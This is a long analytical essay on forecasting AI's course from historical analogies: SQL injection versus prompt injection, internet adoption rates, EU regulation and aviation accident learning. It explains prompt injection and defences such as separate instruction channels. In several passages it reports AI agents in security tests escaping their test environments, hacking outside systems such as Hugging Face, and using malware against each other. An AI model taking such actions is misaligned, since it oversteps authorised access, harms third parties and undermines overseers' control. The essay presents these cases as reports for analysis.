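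Pope also thinks machine learning is too strange for intuitions from other fields to apply. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little harm, or add together the changes from training on two different tasks and get a model that is good at both. Similar changes would usually ruin an encryption system.

Pope accepts that users attack models once companies release them, and that an AI with bad goals would be an adversary. People who favour the security comparison reply that training may be neutral while the AI it produces is not, so developers need to think like defenders when they choose what to train on. Both sides agree that the training process doesn't plot against anyone. They disagree about how often ordinary training would produce an AI that does, and we can't learn that from the history of databases. At Pope's 99%, a developer who used the method on a hundred systems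 should expect about one to go wrong, and the figure doesn't measure how bad that failure would be.

Other critics point out that in computer security, people who report a flaw usually have to demonstrate it before anyone takes them seriously. Firefox's developers make an exception for some crashes, which they fix on the presumption that an attacker could exploit them, but they have a long record of similar crashes that attackers did exploit. There is no comparable record for AI with the wrong goals. The Claude agents that used malware against each other in Anthropic's experiment are a partial example. They acted as adversaries with no attacker involved, but they were pursuing conflicting tasks that the testers had set, so the episode doesn't show that training had given them bad goals.

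Even if elspood is right about the danger, the remedy for SQL injection would not work in the same form. It separates a trusted query from untrusted input, but an AI with the wrong goals can misbehave without any outside text. Several of the patterns in the first table would also fail, because they protect the model that makes the plan and then rely on its plan. Rules that people write and ordinary software enforces would still work, because the software can block a forbidden payment whether the model attempts it because it was tricked or because its goals are wrong, but they would not stop harm from actions the rules allow.

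### A test for old remedies

To judge whether an old remedy will be available again, a forecaster can describe how it worked without using its name, then look for the same mechanism in the new system. For SQL injection, a useful description is that the database set the query's structure before it received the input. "Engineers fixed SQL injection" is less useful because it doesn't identify a mechanism to look for. Checking AI agents for this mechanism shows that they can have the same protection for tasks they can plan in advance.

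The test also works on remedies that nobody has built yet. Telephone networks once sent control tones over the same channel as callers' voices, which let people forge the tones. The industry later moved the signals to a separate channel. The equivalent for a language model would be a separate channel for instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a mature version as one that would let the model read untrusted text for information without letting the text change the model's goals, its permissions or the rules for using its tools. Labels don't meet that standard if the model only tends to follow them.

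Forecasters can apply the same standard when a company announces a new defence. If the company reports only that fewer attacks succeed, the success rate may rise again once attackers adapt. If it can name an action that hidden text cannot make the agent take, however the text is worded, it has rebuilt part of the old remedy. Forecasters can then check how many ordinary tasks the agent can no longer do.

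## Estimating how much faster events will run: the internet

A forecaster who has matched the old threats and the old remedies still has no dates. To get them, the forecaster takes the time each event needed in the source history and divides it by the speed-up factor, k:

new date = new start + (old date − old start) / k

If k is 1, events happen at the same pace as they did with the older technology. If k is 2, each event arrives in half the time.

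Prompt injection and SQL injection make a simple example. A hacker magazine described SQL injection in 1998, and David C puts the peak of attacks around 2010, so the old interval is about 12 years. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022.

| k | Years from naming to peak | Predicted peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Late 2034 |
| 2 | 6 | Late 2028 |
| 4 | 3 | Late 2025 |

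The formula estimates only the date of the peak. SQL injection declined because programmers had a fix for it. Language models don't have one, and the formula can't predict when they will, whatever the value of k.

A prediction that prompt injection will peak "faster" than SQL injection did rules out only dates after 2034. It would be correct whether the peak came in 2024 or 2033.

The forecast with a k of 4 has already failed, because detections of hidden instructions were still rising in May 2026. That was nearly four years after September 2022, so k must be below about 3.3. If attacks are still rising in September 2028, k must be below 2. Until they stop rising, we can only put an upper limit on k.

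To find k, the forecaster has to match a later event. One candidate is the theft, by SQL injection, of about 130 million card numbers from the American payments company Heartland. It came to light about ten years after SQL injection was first described. If a comparable theft by prompt injection came to light in September 2027, five years after prompt injection was named, k would be 2 and the forecast peak would be late 2028. But by September 2027 most of the period the forecast was meant to cover would have passed, leaving only about a year to predict.

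Matching an earlier event leaves more time but gives a less reliable answer. If something took two years in the old history and one year in the new one, k is 2. But if the new start date is off by up to six months, the true value could be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.

### How quickly people took up the internet and AI

Adoption is easier to work with than attacks, because surveys have measured it repeatedly for both the internet and generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, closely following the wording of older government surveys on computers and the internet. They measure internet adoption from April 1995, when the network opened to commercial traffic, and generative AI adoption from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

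About 20% of Americans used the internet in its second year and 60% in its seventh. If use rose steadily in between, the internet took about 4.4 years to reach 39%. Generative AI reached 39% in two years, which makes k about 2.2.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) continues the same researchers' series. It gives a higher figure for the end of 2024, 46%, and 62% for the second quarter of 2026. With these figures, k was about 2.6 after two years and only a little over 2 after three and a half.

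The recent pace is even closer to the internet's. Use of generative AI has grown by about ten percentage points a year since late 2024, while internet use grew by about eight a year between its second and seventh years, so most of AI's lead dates from its first two years. Bick and colleagues think low cost probably explains much of the fast start, since people needed a modem and a subscription to go online, whereas anyone already online could try ChatGPT for free. Low cost helps a product find its first users, but it may do much less to win over people who have already decided they don't need it.

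The choice of start date can matter as much as the data. In 1984, 25% of American workers used a computer for their job, and in 2024 about 27% used generative AI. Bick and colleagues count from the IBM PC of 1981, so computers took three years to reach these levels and AI took two, which makes k 1.5. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II and two other popular computers went on sale, makes k 3.5. The researchers mention the earlier date and disclose that they chose their start dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

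Work use has also sped up relative to computers since then. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 45% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Computers reached a similar share in about 1993, 12 years after the IBM PC, so k is now roughly 3.4. Over the same 18 months, k for all use, measured against the internet, fell.

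European data show another complication. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, looked for the year when each country's share of internet users was similar to its share of generative AI users in 2025, and could match 16 of 35 countries. The matches were made to study inequality, but they also give a k for each of the 16 countries, counting in whole years from 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI.

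| Country | Used generative AI in 2025 (%) | Matching internet year (% online) | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 39.4 | 2003 (41.0) | 2.7 |
| Czechia | 35.4 | 2005 (32.1) | 3.3 |
| Bulgaria | 22.5 | 2006 (24.4) | 3.7 |
| Portugal | 38.7 | 2007 (39.6) | 4.0 |
| Greece | 44.1 | 2010 (44.4) | 5.0 |

Greece has nearly twice Austria's k, but Greeks were only slightly more likely than Austrians to use AI. The difference comes mostly from the internet, which spread late in Greece. A large k can mean that the new technology spread quickly or that the old one spread slowly, so a k from one country may mislead forecasters in another where the old technology spread at a different pace. These figures are also too high for Europe as a whole, because they leave out 12 other EU members, including Germany, France and Sweden. Watanabe couldn't match those countries because the internet there was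 already well past AI's 2025 level in the first year with usable data.

AI and the internet had different users even at the same overall level of use. In the typical matched country, the gap in use between people with the most and the least education was 29 percentage points for AI and 56 for the internet. Watanabe warns that the countries are not a random sample and that the result is weaker when he measures the gap as a ratio. Some of those with little completed education are also young people still at school. Still, a forecaster who uses a single percentage to place AI "where the internet was in 2005" should not assume that the same sorts of people are using it.

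### Two centuries of adoption lags

Economists have also measured the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated this lag for 15 technologies, from steel production to computers, in 166 countries over two centuries. The average was 47 years. Newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones throughout the period, so the acceleration began long before the internet.

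Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. They found an average lag of 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000, which would make k about 3.3. Some of that fall may occur only because the newer technologies are so recent. Nobody can yet have observed a 50-year lag for something invented in 2005, and a country that has barely begun to use a technology provides little or no data for estimating its lag.

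This record is a good reason to expect a k above 1 for AI's arrival in most countries, but a poor basis for choosing the number. The lags in Comin and Hobijn's data averaged 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, and more than half of the variation came from differences between technologies, so the average is of little use for predicting the next technology's lag.

A technology's arrival in a country also doesn't mean that it is widely used there. Fink and colleagues separately measure how intensively countries use technologies after they arrive, and find that developing economies use them about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. This gap has widened for older technologies even as the lags in arrival have shrunk, although it shows signs of closing for those invented since 2000. So a country can get a technology much sooner than it would have a century ago and still wait a long time for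 most of the benefits.

### When the parts speed up unequally

The formula assumes that everything in the source history speeds up by the same factor, which is far from true in computer security. Healey reports that the time before attackers first exploit a disclosed flaw fell from ten months to three hours, a factor of about 2,400. He also reports that organisations take 243 days to patch, but gives no earlier figure for comparison. The value of k for patching is therefore unknown, though it is plainly far below 2,400.

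Unequal speed-ups can change the order of events as well as their dates. Suppose that five years ago organisations also needed 243 days to install a fix. The average organisation would then have installed it about two months before the first attack. Now the first attack comes about eight months before the fix is installed. A forecaster who assumed the same history would replay k times faster would divide both intervals by k and, whatever its value, still predict that the fix is installed first.

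Software development shows the same unevenness within a single trade. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The most advanced tools they studied can work on a task alone. For programmers who had adopted these tools as well as the earlier kinds, lines of code rose about 17-fold, saved changes to the code rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and finished releases by only 30%.

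Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, decide what to release and launch it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two count equally in producing a release, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of releases by only about 26% unless people also put in more effort.

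The researchers could not measure quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Programmers also chose whether to adopt the tools, though the researchers tested for this in several ways. They also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

A forecaster can allow for unequal speeds by splitting the old interval into parts and giving each its own k. If the parts follow one another, the overall factor is:

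k = 1 / (share₁ / k₁ + share₂ / k₂ + …)

Here each share is the fraction of the old interval that the part took up. If half the interval went on technical work that AI makes ten times faster, and half on human decisions that take as long as before, the overall k is 1.8. Making the technical work instantaneous would raise it only to 2. For an overall k of 10, at most a tenth of the old interval can stay at human speed.

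### Will the law be decades late again?

Lawmakers took decades to pass some internet laws but passed others much sooner, so the internet only partly supports the common prediction that they will take decades to catch up with AI. The United States passed the Communications Decency Act in February 1996, ten months after the start date that Bick and colleagues use for the internet. Its best-known provision, Section 230, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The European Union gave online services a narrower protection in 2000.

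These early laws mostly shielded internet companies. Laws that let a regulator inspect and fine the largest companies for how they run their services came much later. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the biggest platforms in August 2023, more than 28 years after the start date. People who complain about the delay usually have this kind of law in mind.

With AI, the equivalent powers arrived much sooner. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, restrict their sale and fine their developers under the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these powers three years and eight months after the release of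 ChatGPT, so k is nearly 8. "Decades late" was therefore a wrong forecast of when such powers would exist in Europe.

Timing the first law of any kind gives a very different answer. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's launch. That is twice as long as the Communications Decency Act took, which makes k about 0.5. But the Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the count should arguably start earlier. A product launch is a poor starting point for timing a law that had already been proposed, though it is a reasonable one for measuring adoption.

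The EU probably moved faster partly because it had already dealt with the internet. By 2021 it had officials with experience of digital companies, a privacy law with large fines, and a draft of the Digital Services Act, so lawmakers didn't have to spend another two decades learning how to regulate a technology company. Replay forecasts have this weakness in general, because people who remember the first history can skip parts of it. Europe's k also may not apply elsewhere, since a country that never built those institutions can't reuse them.

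The law also came earlier in the technology's adoption. About a third of Europeans aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025, while roughly nine in ten were online when the Digital Services Act began to apply to the big platforms.

It is harder to say whether the Act was early relative to the danger. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during negotiations. In July 2026, shortly before the new powers began, agents in an OpenAI security test spent days inside the systems of Hugging Face. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, over agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption means the Act does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates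 OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). A better forecast would be that AI law arrives within a few years of a new kind of product, but its wording and enforcement lag behind what the newest models can do.

### Slow diffusion or a century in a decade

The largest disagreement about k concerns AI's effect on the whole economy and on science. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect k to be small here. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, which is limited by how quickly people and organisations change.

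Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a motor. The large gains came after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around electric power, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, because regulators and managers want evidence before they trust it. They were also unimpressed by the early adoption figures, because many of the people counted as users hardly used AI.

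Newer data partly support them. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that AI assisted with 6.3% of American work hours by the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024, and that workers estimated it saved them 2.2% of their hours. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". Four out of five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but no work task had a rate above 70% among the people who do it.

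Firms appear to be further behind than their staff. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The two figures come from different surveys, and the one for firms counts every firm equally, regardless of size. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to include any business function, so the figure for firms can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

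None of this shows how long diffusion will take. The AI-assisted share of work hours grew by about half in less than two years. It will reach 50% in about 2035 if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, but not until around 2061 if it keeps adding the same number of percentage points each year. Bick and colleagues find that workers who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, which suggests that use will deepen, but we can't yet tell from the data which growth pattern it is following.

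Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that industries with more AI adoption have already had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth, and they found no clear link between AI adoption and employment.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think electricity is the wrong model. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that professionals started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. More importantly, an AI company can use its own models to do AI research. Progress could then accelerate inside a few companies while hospitals and factories were still deciding what to buy.

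In a later joint article, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do more or less everything people can do. They also agreed that a system with such abilities would not behave like one if companies deployed it soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about when such a system will exist, which the history of electricity can't settle.

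William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect a much higher k. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The number of human researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas the research AI can do grows many times over, through more chips and better software. Once AI can do human researchers' work, total research effort would grow at something like AI's rate. They accept that experiments and construction would slow progress, but not by enough to prevent a century's worth in a decade.

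They also think human institutions would not speed up to match. Nearly seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test. With a k of 10, governments would have had eight months. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, but President Kennedy's advisers would still have needed as much time to think and sleep.

So both pairs of writers expect institutions to stay slow, but they disagree about how much this will slow technology down. Narayanan and Kapoor think it mostly will, giving society time to adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse are worried because they think technology can mostly advance without being held back by institutions. In the formula for unequal parts, the disagreement is about how much of the path from an idea to its effects will still run at human speed.

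The GitHub data support Narayanan and Kapoor's view so far. Releases rose by only 30%, even though AI has changed programming more than any other work. But the increase has been larger with each generation of tools. Programmers who had only an AI autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code, raised their releases by about 10%. Demirer and colleagues say that how large the effect becomes depends partly on whether AI can take over more of the later stages, including review.

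The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude ran to 17 million lines of Lean, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release because a computer could check it. That is good evidence for a high k in fields where all the work is thinking and a machine can verify the result. It is weaker evidence for a high k in medicine or energy, where somebody has to run a trial or build a plant.

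Harm may also depend less on diffusion than benefit does. A hospital gains from AI only after many people have changed how they work, but an attacker who exploits a new flaw within three hours needs nobody's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. Defenders can, but organisations still take 243 days to patch, and that delay is the kind of diffusion problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

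For now, a forecaster should expect a low k for events that require many organisations to change, such as a rise in national productivity, but allow for a much higher k for events that a single company or small group can bring about alone.

### Whether history keeps a steady pace

Fisher and Severini raise an objection that choosing a better k for each part doesn't answer. They argue that people who expect AI to transform society have to assume history keeps moving in the same direction and technology keeps advancing exponentially, and that neither assumption can be proved scientifically. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

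Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures. Progress accelerates if new ideas appear faster than new obstacles, stays roughly steady if the two keep pace, and stalls if obstacles appear faster. They cite an estimate that research productivity, the progress a given amount of research yields, halves about every 13 years, which would suggest that obstacles are appearing faster. They doubt that any of the three futures has to be permanent.

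A replay forecast makes both of the assumptions they criticise. It assumes that events will follow the same direction as the source history, in the same order, and that their pace relative to that history, k, will stay constant. The adoption figures show that the second assumption can fail quickly, as k for overall use fell from 2.6 to a little over 2 in 18 months. The objection applies equally to forecasts of slow change. Someone who expects AI to need 40 years because electric motors did is also assuming a constant pace, with a k of 1.

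Forecasters can measure k for adoption every quarter, and the prediction that European regulators would take decades to get powers over AI companies has already failed. Fisher and Severini therefore go too far if they mean that nothing here can be tested. Their objection is strongest against dates far beyond the last matched event. They also point out that believing in rapid progress can help cause it, because companies and governments race to build any technology they expect to be decisive. An alarming forecast can also have the opposite effect, by persuading people to slow down.

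For prompt injection, the evidence so far is consistent with any k below about 3.3. A forecaster who is sure that it will run at least as fast as SQL injection can therefore expect the peak at any time from mid-2026 to late 2034. The forecaster could narrow that range by estimating k from the modern equivalent of whatever drove the old peak. David C links the 2010 peak to the spread of databases through websites that few people had protected, so the closest equivalent is the spread of AI agents with access to email, files and payments. The k of about 2 for generative AI in general would put the peak in late 2028, but that figure includes casual chatbot users, and agents with that kind of access may be spreading at a quite different speed.

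## Checking whether accidents can teach: aviation

People who expect AI to turn out well often point to flying, which was deadly at first and became very safe through engineering and experience. The best-known version of this forecast comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he responds to the fear that a slightly flawed superintelligence would take over the world as soon as somebody turned it on. He compares this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand people on board without testing it, which he thinks nobody would be stupid enough to do. Airliners took decades of fine-tuning to become safe, and he expects AI to need the same.

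LeCun also explains why the danger might look worse than it is. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise, and most people couldn't follow an explanation of how it works. His most important claim, quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, is that getting AI safety slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but "will not wipe out humanity".

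TIME's editors added a note that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of passengers. LeCun's forecast allows for deaths, because he predicts that AI will go through a cycle of learning from accidents, in which people survive failures, investigate them, share what they find and change the design to remove the fault.

### How safe flying became

Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (2025). Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures from 1959 to 2025, with a rate 60% lower in the last ten years than in the ten before. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts turboprops as well and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025.

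Arnold Barnett of MIT prefers to measure a passenger's chance of dying each time they board. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his figures for the whole world:

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying has roughly halved every decade. Barnett measured the decline without trying to separate its causes, though he suggests that better technology, training and the work of safety agencies all contributed. We therefore don't know how much of the improvement came from studying accidents.

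The totals also depend on which accidents are counted. Boeing's list for 2025 omits Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 whose crash killed 241 people on board, because an international study group had classed the type of accident as unknown. Including it would raise Boeing's count of deaths on board that year from 67 to 308.

### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet, which entered service in May 1952, was the first jet airliner. It flew so high that its cabin had to be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside. The metal stretched during each flight and relaxed on landing, which can cause fatigue, the growth of tiny cracks under repeated loads.

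British rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its normal pressure, and De Havilland tested a Comet cabin to twice normal pressure. In 1953 it pressurised the same cabin thousands more times to check for fatigue. A window corner cracked after 16,000 cycles, more than the 10,000 flights the company intended each Comet to make.

FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a history by the US aviation regulator, describes three crashes within a year:

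- On 2 May 1953 a Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian inquiry blamed the storm.
- On 10 January 1954 another broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. The fleet stopped flying while de Havilland made changes to address every cause its engineers could think of. They considered fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody knew why the aircraft had crashed.
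- On 8 April a third broke up near Naples, killing 21. Britain withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

Investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate flights. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a rupture would not be explosive. The cabin split at a window corner after about 3,060 flights, of which 1,230 were real and the rest simulated. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

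De Havilland's fatigue test had misled the company because it used the cabin from the earlier pressure test. The extra pressure had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue than it was in the cabins that carried passengers, which had never been through this.

In July 1956 a new British rule required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a cabin they had not already used for strength tests. The Comet didn't carry passengers again until 1958, and rivals such as Boeing's 707 took much of the market. According to the FAA, the whole industry learned from the Comet how pressurised cabins fatigue.

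### Investigations and confidential reports

A thorough investigation is of limited use if nobody has to act on its findings. In 1960 two airliners collided over Brooklyn in circumstances similar to those of a collision four years earlier. Fiebig (2019), in *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, recounts that this time the FAA published an analysis of the causes and made the preventive measures compulsory. Such rules are relatively easy to enforce because a country can deny landing rights to an airline that ignores them.

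An international agreement makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the agreement requires. The figure was 19% in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025. But a higher completion rate doesn't always go with a lower accident rate. The former Soviet countries in IATA's data had the highest completion rate, 81%, and about twice the global accident rate. North Asia completed 67% and had the lowest accident rate. This may be because airlines can learn from reports published anywhere.

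Accidents are now too rare to be the main source of lessons, so airlines also need to learn from near misses. At the 1959 rate, 100,000 flights would have included three or four fatal accidents, compared with about 0.02 at today's rate.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United had warned its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines.

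The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because NASA doesn't punish pilots. Analysts remove anything that could identify the person reporting, warn whoever can correct the problem, and put reports in a public database. The system receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

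People who report a mistake also get some legal protection. According to *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

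### The 737 MAX

Regulators also have to certify an aircraft's design before it can carry passengers. This system was more than half a century old when Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

The cause involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. Most pilots didn't know it existed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. The test pilot called the condition "catastrophic", but Boeing withheld the result from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

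The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do some certification work on its behalf, and several failed to report possible safety problems. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, link many of these failures to Boeing's rush to compete with a new Airbus.

Nobody understood the Comet's danger until the investigation, but somebody inside Boeing had seen the MAX's danger in a test before the aircraft carried passengers. Decades of accident reports didn't help because the company kept the result to itself. AI developers who are racing each other have a similar reason to keep bad results quiet.

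### What the learning needed

Learning from accidents depended on conditions that aviation mostly met:

1. **Failures were frequent.** Early jets crashed often enough for engineers to find patterns. Later, near misses took the place of many crashes, which works only if people hear about them, and governments kept many near misses with nuclear weapons secret.
2. **The damage was bounded.** The three Comet crashes killed 99 people. Even the worst accident between airliners, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 and left everyone else free to learn from it.
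3. **The industry survived.** Passengers kept flying, often in a rival's aircraft. Passenger airships never got this chance, because the business effectively ended after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937.
4. **Investigators could find the cause.** They recovered 70% of the Elba aircraft from the sea and reproduced the failure in a tank.
5. **Rivals shared the lessons.** Boeing's engineers could use what Britain had learned from de Havilland's mistake.

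A replay forecast based on aviation usually assumes that AI will meet all of these conditions, and then adds that it will happen faster.

### Why a faster calendar may not help

The fatal accident rate for jets fell by at least six-sevenths in the ten years after 1959. Engineers learned from flights and failures, and time mattered only because it brought more of both. With a speed-up factor of 10, AI could make the same progress in a year only if that year contained as many useful failures as the decade did and enough time to understand them.

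Developers might be able to learn from everyday AI mistakes, because chatbots answer so many questions that a developer can find a common error within days, correct it and check the result. Rare failures take much longer to check. To be 95% confident that a new aircraft type has no more than one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, a regulator would need to see about 17 million flights without a fatal accident. All the world's airlines together take more than five months to fly that many, and a single new type would take many years.

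Investigations don't get faster just because products arrive faster, much as organisations still take months to install security fixes. Two and a half years passed between the Elba crash and the new British rule on fatigue testing, and IATA notes that investigations still routinely take more than a year. AI companies replace their leading models every few months. If investigating a serious failure took a year and a new model came out every four months, the developer would have released three more models by the time it had the findings. The findings would still be useful if those models shared the fault, but the developer wouldn't know in advance whether they did.

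### Driverless cars

Driverless cars meet most of aviation's conditions. They drive enough for minor failures to be common, each crash harms a limited number of people, and the cars record what happened. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

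This is good evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers with an average record would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. A difference of one or two could easily be chance.

In 2026, authorities and Waymo also reacted to problems with its cars before a disaster happened. On 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On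 The Same Day* (November 2026).

Because every car runs the same software, one correction can reach the whole fleet at once, whereas millions of human drivers would each have to learn the same lesson. But one fault can also affect every car at once, much as the Comet's window design endangered every plane that shared it. For example, several Waymo cars made the same mistake at the closure.

Driverless cars also benefit from investigators who already deal with transport accidents. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber became the first self-driving car to kill a pedestrian. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how another researcher used the published investigations to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational as well as technical problems. It also notes that no such reports exist for most other AI failures.

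### What AI incident databases can teach

The AI Incident Database is meant to give the rest of AI a shared record like aviation's. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, wanted developers to be able to look up what had gone wrong in products like theirs. An engineer adding automatic translation to a social network, for example, could find the case of a man who was arrested after his "good morning" was translated as "attack them". McGregor also noted that AI failures are harder to catalogue than aircraft accidents because they can happen almost anywhere people use AI, while aircraft accidents all happen in much the same setting.

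By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. NASA's system receives about twice that many reports of aviation problems in a typical month. The difference in content matters more than the difference in number, because the AI reports come mostly from the news, and journalists rarely learn enough about a system to explain why it failed. The editors began recording official responses from companies and others in 2023, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then have one.

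Richards and colleagues found that companies that were easy to identify were no more likely to respond. Many incidents at large technology companies brought few or no formal responses. Deepfakes by unknown makers led to the strongest demands for action and new laws. The researchers warn that the database is not a representative sample, but they think it is a good record of how society reacts to AI failures, even if engineers can't learn from it how to prevent them.

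The database also can't show whether AI is getting safer, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems involved. Aviation accident rates are calculated by dividing accidents by flights. If AI incidents doubled while use tripled, the risk per use would fall by a third, but the database would show only the doubling.

Incentives to prevent harm are also weaker than in aviation. Fiebig argues that airlines have a strong reason to prevent crashes because the people on board are their customers. When attackers stole the data of more than 143 million people from the credit-rating company Equifax in 2017, most of the victims had never chosen to deal with the company, so they couldn't take their business elsewhere. The same is true of people whom an AI rejects for a job or imitates in a scam.

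### Models that left their tests

In 2026, the most advanced models came closer to aviation's pattern of failure followed by correction. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had ignored evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google confirmed similar failures that summer. An OpenAI test had also led to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

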